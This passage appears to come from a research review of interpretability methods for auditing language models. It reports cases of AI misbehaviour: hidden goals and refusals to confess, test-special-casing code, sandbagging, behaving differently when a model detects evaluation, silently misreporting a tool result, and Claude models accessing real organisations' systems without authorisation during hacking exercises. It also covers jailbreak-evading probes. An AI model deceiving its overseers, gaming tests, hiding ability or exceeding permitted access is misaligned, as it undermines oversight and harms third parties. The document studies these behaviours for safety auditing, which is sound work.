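To learn which tools work in general, rather than on a single model with a single flaw, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess. Some models saw only examples of good answers, while others also saw confessions marked as bad.

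The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The three best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts for the target, which raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. None of the three used the target's internals.

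Five other tools did: an SAE, an activation oracle, the logit lens and two kinds of steering. Their average effect depended on how the target had learned its behaviour.

| Target learned the behaviour from | Training against confessing | Effect of internal tools, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Good answers only | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Good answers only | Less than 1 point |
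| Documents | Good answers and confessions | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Good answers and confessions | −3.8 points |

One tool, steering towards honesty, pulls these averages down, with an overall success rate of only 22.3%. It made models confess to misbehaviour they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads. On the easiest targets, in the first row, the other four internal tools averaged about 51%, compared with 40% for chat alone, but one of the prompt-writing tools reached 86.6%. On the hardest targets, in the last row, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

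Internal tools could still make a large difference for a particular behaviour. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. On the easiest version, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the SAE and 14 with the activation oracle. It succeeded in 15 runs with each of two prompt-writing tools.

None of the internal tools helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The SAE, the logit lens and the activation oracle were all run on 50 generic prompts. If none of those prompts came from an Anthropic researcher, there may have been nothing unusual for the tools to detect. Any interpretability method, whether it targets content or routing, has this problem when the auditor hasn't triggered the behaviour.

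Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent often failed to act on useful evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that handled only the test cases. The SAE surfaced features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might have used this clue better, so the results may understate how useful internal tools are. Because none of the tools traced routing, AuditBench can't show whether tracing it would help.

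### Unspoken evaluation awareness

Audits of real models can't be checked against a known answer, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. As described earlier, steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising tests raised its rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to roughly 8%.

A content method had also found signs of this problem. Anthropic's researchers compared versions of Sonnet 4.5 from different points in its training and inspected the SAE features whose activity had changed most. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that features for evaluation awareness had become much more active on alignment tests. The comparison ranks features by how much they changed, whatever they represent, so researchers don't need a hypothesis in advance.

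The same comparison revealed nothing particularly concerning in Opus 4.6. However, it detects only changes during the stretch of training it covers, so it could miss a model that recognised tests throughout. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for test awareness more directly by using an NLA to describe 50 random tokens from each transcript. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if any description referred to a test.

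| Transcripts from Opus 4.6 | Share showing awareness |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| A test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Use of Claude Code inside Anthropic | 4% |
| Real conversations on claude.ai | Under 1% |

In the destructive-actions test, Claude never said it suspected a test. The NLA's rate exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and Claude voiced no suspicion on seven of those ten.

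The researchers treated the 4% rate from Claude Code as a rough noise level. That figure comes from 2 of 50 transcripts, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation that scores 6% or 7% may not differ from ordinary use.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects a test, so the researchers checked whether the NLA's rate changed as expected. Steering the model towards evaluation awareness raised the rate on all six evaluations tested, and steering away lowered it. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, for instance by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone with a puzzling lab result. The rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though some of the differences were within the noise. These results support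 using the rate to compare evaluations, but a rate of 26% on coding problems doesn't mean that Claude believes 26% of them are tests, since the figure would change if the researchers read more tokens.

It is less clear how much this awareness affects behaviour. For the system card, Anthropic suppressed four directions for evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6, one at a time. Suppressing one of them moderately increased misaligned behaviour in automated audits, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. On three tests of more drastic misbehaviour, including blackmail, the rate stayed near zero whichever direction was suppressed. Anthropic points out that checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also check in real use.

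Content methods therefore supplied the hypothesis here, and interventions gave it some support. Tracing could identify which words in a prompt make a model suspect it is being tested. Developers could then remove those cues instead of rewriting whole prompts.

### Russian replies to English prompts

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room, and Claude replied in Russian.

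The vodka doesn't seem to explain why Claude replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian at the word "next", before the vodka came up, and an SAE feature for Russia became active at the same word. Claude still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the NLA's descriptions repeatedly referred to the language Claude would use long before Claude used it. References to other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the NLA wasn't mentioning languages at random.

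According to the NLA's descriptions, Claude was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers guessed that it had learned to look for a user's "real" language from training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated reply. They searched for such examples and found them.

This is the clearest case of an audit using a content method to find a probable cause in the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that a question-answering tool would have done as well, because nobody would have thought to ask it whether the user was secretly Russian. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would decisively test the explanation.

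Tracing might have shown which words in the prompt activated the Russia feature. That would have explained the single reply in more detail, but would not by itself have led anyone to look for bad translations.

The NLA helped the researchers investigate a second oddity, which they call answer thrashing. On one geometry problem, Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated an area of 24 but kept writing 48, with growing signs of frustration. The researchers already suspected that the model had memorised problems with wrong answers, and the NLA's descriptions helped them trace the behaviour to the training data.

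### The misreported tool result

The best evidence for routing methods from a real audit is the case described earlier, in which Opus 4.6 silently replaced a tool's wrong answer, 492, with the correct 491. Anthropic discovered this behaviour through automated conversations with the model. Both kinds of interpretability method helped only afterwards, in working out what the behaviour meant.

The system card and the later NLA paper give different accounts of the investigation. According to the system card, an initial analysis found features related to bugs and deception, which made the researchers suspect that Claude was deliberately misleading the user. An attribution graph then pointed to a more benign explanation, that Claude was relying on an answer it had already worked out. According to the NLA paper, the NLA's descriptions had suggested this explanation first, and the graph confirmed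 it.

In both versions, the graph added information about what produced the number. Deception features can show that a model associates its answer with deception, but not whether this association caused the answer. The graph traced the answer to two sources, neither of which represented deceiving the user.

The deception features became active only after Claude had answered, which also counts against a plan to deceive. Unlike the timing, the graph also supported a specific alternative explanation.

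The behaviour can still cause harm despite its benign cause, because a user who relies on the tool would get a false report of what it returned. Claude seems to have detected the problem afterwards. When the researchers had it continue the conversation as the user, it wrote replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" The graph still matters for choosing a remedy, because training against an intention to deceive might do little to fix a model that favours its own arithmetic over its tools' output.

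### The cybersecurity incidents

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. It later found a fourth. In all four, a model working on a simulated hacking exercise gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

Anthropic first said the models seemed to have believed these systems were part of the simulation. In a fuller assessment in September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Anthropic is most concerned about the incident involving Claude Mythos 5.

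Most of the support for this came from experiments on transcripts. The researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 pieces of evidence from the incident, one at a time, and the copies classified 79% as coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled the evidence as real in about 1% of its steps.

They also edited the transcript shortly before the most harmful decision and let the model continue. When they added signs that the target was real, Mythos 5 said it might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without these signs. It abandoned its plan against the real service only when the edited transcript stated outright that the service was real, and in 22% of those runs it then looked for a simulated substitute.

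The internal evidence supported the same conclusion but was much weaker. Mythos 5 referred to its environment as simulated at 234 steps. At 44 of these (19%), the NLA's descriptions indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text questioned whether it was simulated. A second tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" scored highly at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.

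Both are content methods, and Anthropic says only that they "weakly" suggest a gap between what Mythos 5 said and what it represented. NLA descriptions often include false details, so some of the 44 cases are probably noise. In follow-up conversations where the model defended its actions, the NLA sometimes described the answer as a rationalisation. But an answer that argues for continuing reads much the same whether or not the model believes it, so the NLA may only have been describing the text.

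The evidence about a second model, which Anthropic uses only for research, has a similar weakness. In 210 answers, this model said it would not attack real targets but carried on with its task. The NLA's descriptions showed a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of these answers, and no reliable sign when the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. If that comparison group was the 15 remaining answers in which the model said it would not proceed, it would contain no such signs about half the time even if the true rate were the same in both groups.

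The researchers could explain much of the behaviour in Claude Opus 4.7 without looking at the model's internals. The model openly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission. Giving it evidence that the company was real made little difference, but telling it clearly that it lacked permission stopped the behaviour.

Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. The assessment reports no routing analysis, but such an analysis could help explain one of its results. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 55% after one further turn and 40% after three. The model may have attended less to the reminder as its own actions accumulated, or it may have attended to the reminder just as much while something else outweighed it. Researchers could test this by restoring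 the attention weights from a run where the reminder worked. This would be difficult on such long transcripts, but the answer would help developers decide whether to repeat reminders or change how the model weighs them.

### What tracing has added

The table shows which approach contributed most at each stage of these investigations.

| Investigation | Hypothesis | Confirmation | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
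| Hidden-objective game, no training data | Conversation and NLA | NLA | Not part of the task |
| Evaluation awareness | SAE and NLA | Steering and rewritten prompts | Not established |
| Russian replies | NLA | SAE and edited prompts | Training data |
| Misreported tool result | SAE or NLA | Attribution graph | Attribution graph, for the mechanism |
| Mythos 5 incident | Written reasoning | Edited transcripts | Not established |

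No routing method in these cases found a problem that content methods had missed. The tool-result case comes closest, but there the graph ruled out a suspected problem rather than revealing a new one. That is still useful, because wrongly concluding that a model is deceptive could lead developers to pursue the wrong fix.

This may reflect how researchers have used routing methods more than what they can do. AuditBench and the NLA version of the auditing game didn't include routing methods. Attribution graphs also start from a chosen output, so they are better suited to finding causes than to forming hypotheses. Most published audits focus more on detecting problems than on explaining them, which favours content methods.

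A fair comparison would need one group of models with a flaw in what they represent, such as a hidden goal, and another group that represent the same things as a healthy model but use them differently. For example, a model in the second group might represent both the developer's instructions and a conflicting instruction in a document, and follow the document only when it appears to come from a bank. A probe could find both instructions in this model and in a healthy one.

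In a comparison of the two approaches, auditors would get chat alone, chat with content methods, chat with routing methods, or all three, with the same budget of tokens and computing power. They should choose, without hints, which layers to study. Researchers should score separately whether an auditor names the flaw, predicts which new prompts will trigger it, and identifies what in the prompt causes it.

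The test should also include benign models, to count false alarms. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two. A person working with an auditing agent flagged neither of them, and identified three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic. But the sabotage models weren't trained to hide what they were doing, and five models are too few to estimate how often such an audit would give a wrong result.

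If auditors succeed 13% of the time with one set of tools and 3% with another, researchers need about 115 runs with each set to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also need many different models, because repeating the same game 115 times mainly shows which tools suit that game. If routing methods did no better than content methods even at finding causes in the second group, auditors would have little reason to use them.

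## Audits of dangerous capabilities

Audits of dangerous capabilities test for harmful things a model could do if it tried, or if a user persuaded it to try, while alignment audits test for harmful things it tends to do. Developers mainly test for capabilities in cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and automated AI research, and use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs.

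A model that knows facts about a subject can't necessarily carry out tasks in it. For example, it may be able to explain what a software vulnerability is but fail to find one in a large program. A model that can find one may still fail to do so in a test, either because the testers gave it poor tools or because it is deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. A test result is therefore a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

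### Concepts and skills

One argument for using routing methods in these audits is that a capability is a computation, a series of steps that turns a request into a result. Finding a feature for "pathogen" doesn't show that a model can do any laboratory work, since a model needs that concept even to summarise a news story about flu. A traced mechanism describes the computation itself, so it might show that the model has the skill.

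The first half of this argument is right about skills, though content methods can sometimes show that a model knows a fact. In the harmful-intent study described earlier, Claude often represented which option was correct even when it chose the wrong one.

Attribution graphs start from an output, so researchers can trace how a model finds a vulnerability only after they have seen it find one. The graph could explain how the skill works, but the auditor would already know that the model has it.

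The mechanisms traced so far also cover much shorter tasks than these audits do, such as writing a line of verse, doing a short sum or choosing a chess move. Even a complete account of each step in a long task would be little help in predicting how reliably the model completes the whole task. Two models could use the same mechanisms and still pose very different risks, because small differences in reliability at each step compound. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 37% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish 0.6%.

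To find a skill that a model has never displayed, researchers would have to read it from the weights. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies whether this is possible in a one-layer transformer. One obstacle is that features share a limited number of dimensions, so the weights can strongly connect two features even when the connection is useless or harmful to the model. An auditor who treated such connections as meaningful could conclude that a model has a mechanism that it never uses.

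The argument is right about what would count as internal evidence of a skill, but nobody can yet produce that evidence for the skills that worry auditors.

### How developers and evaluators decide

In 2026, decisions about dangerous capabilities still rest on what models do in tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judges, with some uncertainty, that the model can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion because Opus 5.5 performed much like Mythos 5.1 across the evaluations and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold.

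Outside evaluators use similar evidence. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, assessed the AI research abilities of Mythos 5.1 mainly using information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It also had access to the model for ten working days, with its written reasoning visible, and ran a few tasks of its own. METR concluded that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on one task, in which the model had to speed up the training of a small language model, and on another questionnaire and interview.

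None of these judgements cites a feature or a circuit. Developers do use internal evidence in alignment audits, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did for Opus 4.6. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the alignment-audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, internal readouts linked the model's awareness of being tested to a choice it made. This bears indirectly on capability tests, because a model that notices tests is better able to underperform on them.

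Behavioural tests are good at showing that a capability exists, because one clear success is enough, but they are much weaker at showing that it doesn't. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has this problem in a related area. Its first claim about misalignment is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but the first limitation it lists is that those capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes.

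### Detecting underperformance

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK government's AI Security Institute tested how well auditors can detect models that hide their abilities. In the game, one team prepared five models and another had to identify the sandbaggers. Two models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbagging. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and Oak only on a set of hacking puzzles. The other three hid nothing, though two behaved oddly in ways that might look suspicious.

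The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use linear probes for deception. They classified only Oak correctly. They flagged all three harmless models and wrote that Cedar was the only one they were confident should be deployed. They gave a 95% chance of sandbagging to a model that was just a copy of the small model they had been given for comparison, padded with layers that did nothing. (The rules rewarded confident answers, so they may have exaggerated.)

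The auditors then had another 80 hours and could train the models. After they trained Cedar on a single correct solution, its scores rose so much across several tasks that the auditors raised their probability that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. They also cleared one harmless model. But they lost confidence in their correct verdict on Oak, so they ended with two right answers out of five, fewer than coin flips would give on average.

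The probes gave the auditors better evidence on Cedar than they realised. Cedar's deception scores were high on many tasks, and analysis after the game showed that they fell when the model used its full ability. The auditors didn't trust the scores, and they had some reason not to. The probes also reacted to harmless habits such as using double negatives, and a small set of comparison conversations made a harmless model look deceptive. On noughts and crosses, Cedar's deception scores were higher when it played well than when it blundered. The probes didn't work at all on Oak. The auditors discovered this by checking whether the scores rose when they told the model to underperform.

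After the game, the researchers tried several more methods, knowing which models were guilty. The table compares these with the methods used during the game.

| Method | Cedar, many tasks | Oak, one task | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Missed | Some suspicion | Often looked suspicious |
| Prompting | Missed | Some suspicion | Often improved too |
| Deception probes | Detected | Missed | Some false alarms |
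| Probes trained on sandbagging, after the game | Detected on some tasks | Missed | Not a clear improvement |
| SAE features, after the game | Some suspicious features | Some suspicious features | False alarms likely |
| Adding noise to the weights, after the game | Small, unreliable gains | Small, unreliable gains | Gains without sandbagging too |
| Training on one correct solution | Detected | Detectable, but tested only after the game | Sometimes improved too |

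The SAE features included some for hedging and programming errors, which might have made an auditor suspicious. But in the original Llama model, which wasn't sandbagging, the most active feature on the tests was about refusing unethical requests, even though the model didn't refuse anything.

Adding noise to a model might reveal hidden ability if it disrupts whatever is suppressing the skill. Researchers divided a model's best accuracy with noise by its accuracy without it. The average ratio was 1.09 when models were sandbagging and 1.04 when they were performing well, a gap too small to identify a sandbagger reliably.

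Training on one correct solution brought out the full ability of both sandbaggers, but the size of the gain doesn't measure how much they were hiding. Oak gained about 35 percentage points on the hacking puzzles, although it had been hiding only 13 points of ability. Some harmless models gained 10 points on other tasks. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. If a developer trains every model this way before testing, the results will be closer to the model's true ability whether or not it was sandbagging.

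This advice has limits. Training on other tasks helped with Cedar but not with Oak, so auditors need correct solutions to the task under test, and open-ended research may not have any. The sandbaggers in the game were also trained directly to underperform. A model that chose to underperform for its own reasons might be easier to detect, because it would have to represent what it was doing. Alternatively, it might behave well whenever it recognised that it was being trained. The game had too few models, and only one team of auditors, so it can't give reliable error rates for any method.

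### Attention heads during sandbagging

The game didn't test any routing methods. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, come closer to doing so. They gave four open models the same 400 questions twice, once with instructions to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer wrongly, and recorded every attention head's output just before the answer. They then measured how strongly each pair of heads varied together across questions:

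$$S_{ij} = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_r \log\left(1 - \rho_{ij,r}^2\right)$$

Each $\rho_{ij,r}$ is a correlation between the outputs of heads $i$ and $j$ along one pair of directions. A correlation of 0.5 adds 0.14 to the score, and one of 0.9 adds 0.83, so the score depends mostly on strong correlations. The researchers kept the highest-scoring quarter of head pairs as connections and sorted the heads into groups that were closely connected when the model was honest.

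Attention heads had fewer connections within their own group when the model was sandbagging, across all four models and all four ways of forming groups. The drop was 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points of all possible connections, while rewording the honest prompt changed the figure by at most 0.24 points. Switching off the heads that had lost the most connections recovered more of the suppressed accuracy than switching off random heads, and reduced accuracy on the honest prompt by at most 1.25 points.

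They also trained small adjustments to the selected heads using a few correct answers. On a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to weapons, Llama-3.3-70B scored 14.5% when told to underperform. The adjustments raised this to 62.9%, compared with 57.9% for a standard form of fine-tuning. Guessing on these four-option questions would give about 25%, and a model that scores well below that probably recognises many of the right answers and avoids them. An auditor might therefore have been suspicious without looking inside the model.

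The advantage of adjusting heads was less clear on four models trained to underperform. On three of them, showing the model five worked examples or starting its answer for it worked about as well as the head adjustments, or better.

This is weak evidence for routing as a target, because two heads can vary together without exchanging information. For example, heads in the same layer can be connected in this analysis even though they can't send information to each other within that layer. Niyigaba and colleagues say they haven't established a causal link between these networks and sandbagging. They also tested whether they could recover ability they knew was there, which is easier than telling a sandbagging model from a weak one.

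Anthropic's study of harmful intent explains a loss of performance in much more detail, because QK attribution identified its cause. But the researchers knew from the start that the model could answer every question. An auditor testing for an unfamiliar skill wouldn't know in advance whether the model had it.

### Whether training removes an ability

In the same study, the base model, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant, answered every question correctly even when the user seemed to intend harm. The assistant training therefore affected whether the model used its knowledge, without removing that knowledge. The researchers don't know whether this training built the mechanism for withholding answers or extended an existing one.

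The same uncertainty matters when a developer tries to remove a dangerous capability. The model may stop showing the capability because the mechanism is gone or because something now prevents the model from using it. Taylor and colleagues warn that shallow attempts at removal could accidentally cause sandbagging.

Early studies suggested that fine-tuning changes little. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) found that it usually makes small, localised changes that barely alter a model's underlying capabilities. It also concluded that developers need other methods to delete unsafe capabilities. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) compared a base model with three fine-tuned versions by patching activations from one model into another. The circuit that tracks things mentioned in a text remained in all three and did the same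 job better than in the base model.

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found a similar result in a task where a model completes a sentence with the right person's name. Fine-tuning strengthened the existing heads and caused others to perform the same function, but added no new kind of mechanism, even after longer training. It also strengthened heads that make the right answer less likely.

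*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) disagrees in part. It argues that researchers should study tasks a model does poorly before fine-tuning, and it found that new circuits emerged on such tasks. The connections between components changed more than the components themselves. The disagreement may partly be about definitions, because a new arrangement of old components could count as either a new mechanism or a re-routed old one.

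These studies mostly concern small, harmless tasks, and they examine how models gain abilities more than how they lose them. If removing an ability also works mainly by changing connections, the parts needed for a dangerous skill could remain in place, and a little further training might reconnect them. A content method would then be a poor guide to whether the skill was gone. A probe that still finds hazardous knowledge is a useful warning, but a negative result may mean that the probe was applied to the wrong part of the model or trained to detect the wrong thing.

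Routing methods could help if researchers had traced the skill before removing it. They could then patch activations from the original model into the treated one, one component at a time, to see whether the skill returned and which connection had been suppressing it. But nobody has traced a dangerous skill in enough detail, so retraining is the more practical test. The auditor should train both the treated model and a similar model that never had the skill on a few examples. If the treated model learns much faster, the developer probably hasn't removed the skill.

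### Ruling a capability in or out

Studying information routing or content representation currently gives auditors little help in showing that a model has a dangerous capability or that it lacks one. Both are mainly useful for detecting when a model underperforms. The model's behaviour provides the best evidence for all three tasks.

| Job | Content methods | Routing methods | Best current evidence |
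|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling a capability in | Can show knowledge, but not skill | Can explain a skill already seen | One clear success on a realistic task |
| Ruling it out | Can miss relevant representations | Would need a far more complete account of the model | Repeated failure after strong prompting, good tools and further training |
| Spotting underperformance | Can give a warning, with false alarms | Can explain suppression of a known skill | A large gain from one correct example, compared with harmless models |

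Content methods have the advantage at spotting underperformance, because probes at least caught one sandbagger that transcripts and prompts had missed. Routing methods might do better on a model like Oak, where probes failed. Testing this would require a new game with more sandbaggers that underperform on a single task, and with weak but honest models whose skills nobody has suppressed. If QK attribution found the same apparent suppression in the honest models, it would be raising false alarms, as the probes did.

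### Probes for misuse

Finding a dangerous capability doesn't always stop a developer from releasing the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic's announcement of an earlier version, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), said that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

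Once a developer knows that a model has a dangerous skill, the next task is to detect attempts to use it. Content methods suit this task better than routing methods because detection depends on what a request means. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in public versions of Gemini.

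A simple linear probe averages its score over every token. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a harmful request of 100 tokens makes up about 0.01% of the average, so the probe will almost certainly miss it. The researchers' preferred probe scores each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result:

$$\max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

Here $v_j$ is the evidence of an attack at token $j$, and $\alpha_j$ is the learned weight on that token. The full probe combines ten sets of these values. The table compares both probes with a separate copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash that reads the prompt and classifies it.

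| Error | Averaged linear probe | Preferred probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack requests missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that build up over a conversation missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
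| Attacks using known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks disguised by another model missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The preferred probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language-model classifiers, because Gemini has already computed the activations. The researchers trained it only on short prompts. Training another type of probe on long prompts gave slightly better overall results, but made training 22 times as expensive.

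False alarms remain a problem because attacks are rare. Given a million ordinary coding requests and 100 short attack requests, the preferred probe would catch about 91 of the attacks and flag about 7,000 harmless requests. The researchers therefore also tested a two-stage system, in which the probe decides the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower overall error than the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error overlapped.

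A determined attacker can still get past these systems. The preferred probe missed more than 40% of the attacks that another model had disguised, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. They also studied only what users send to the model, so these probes would not catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request.
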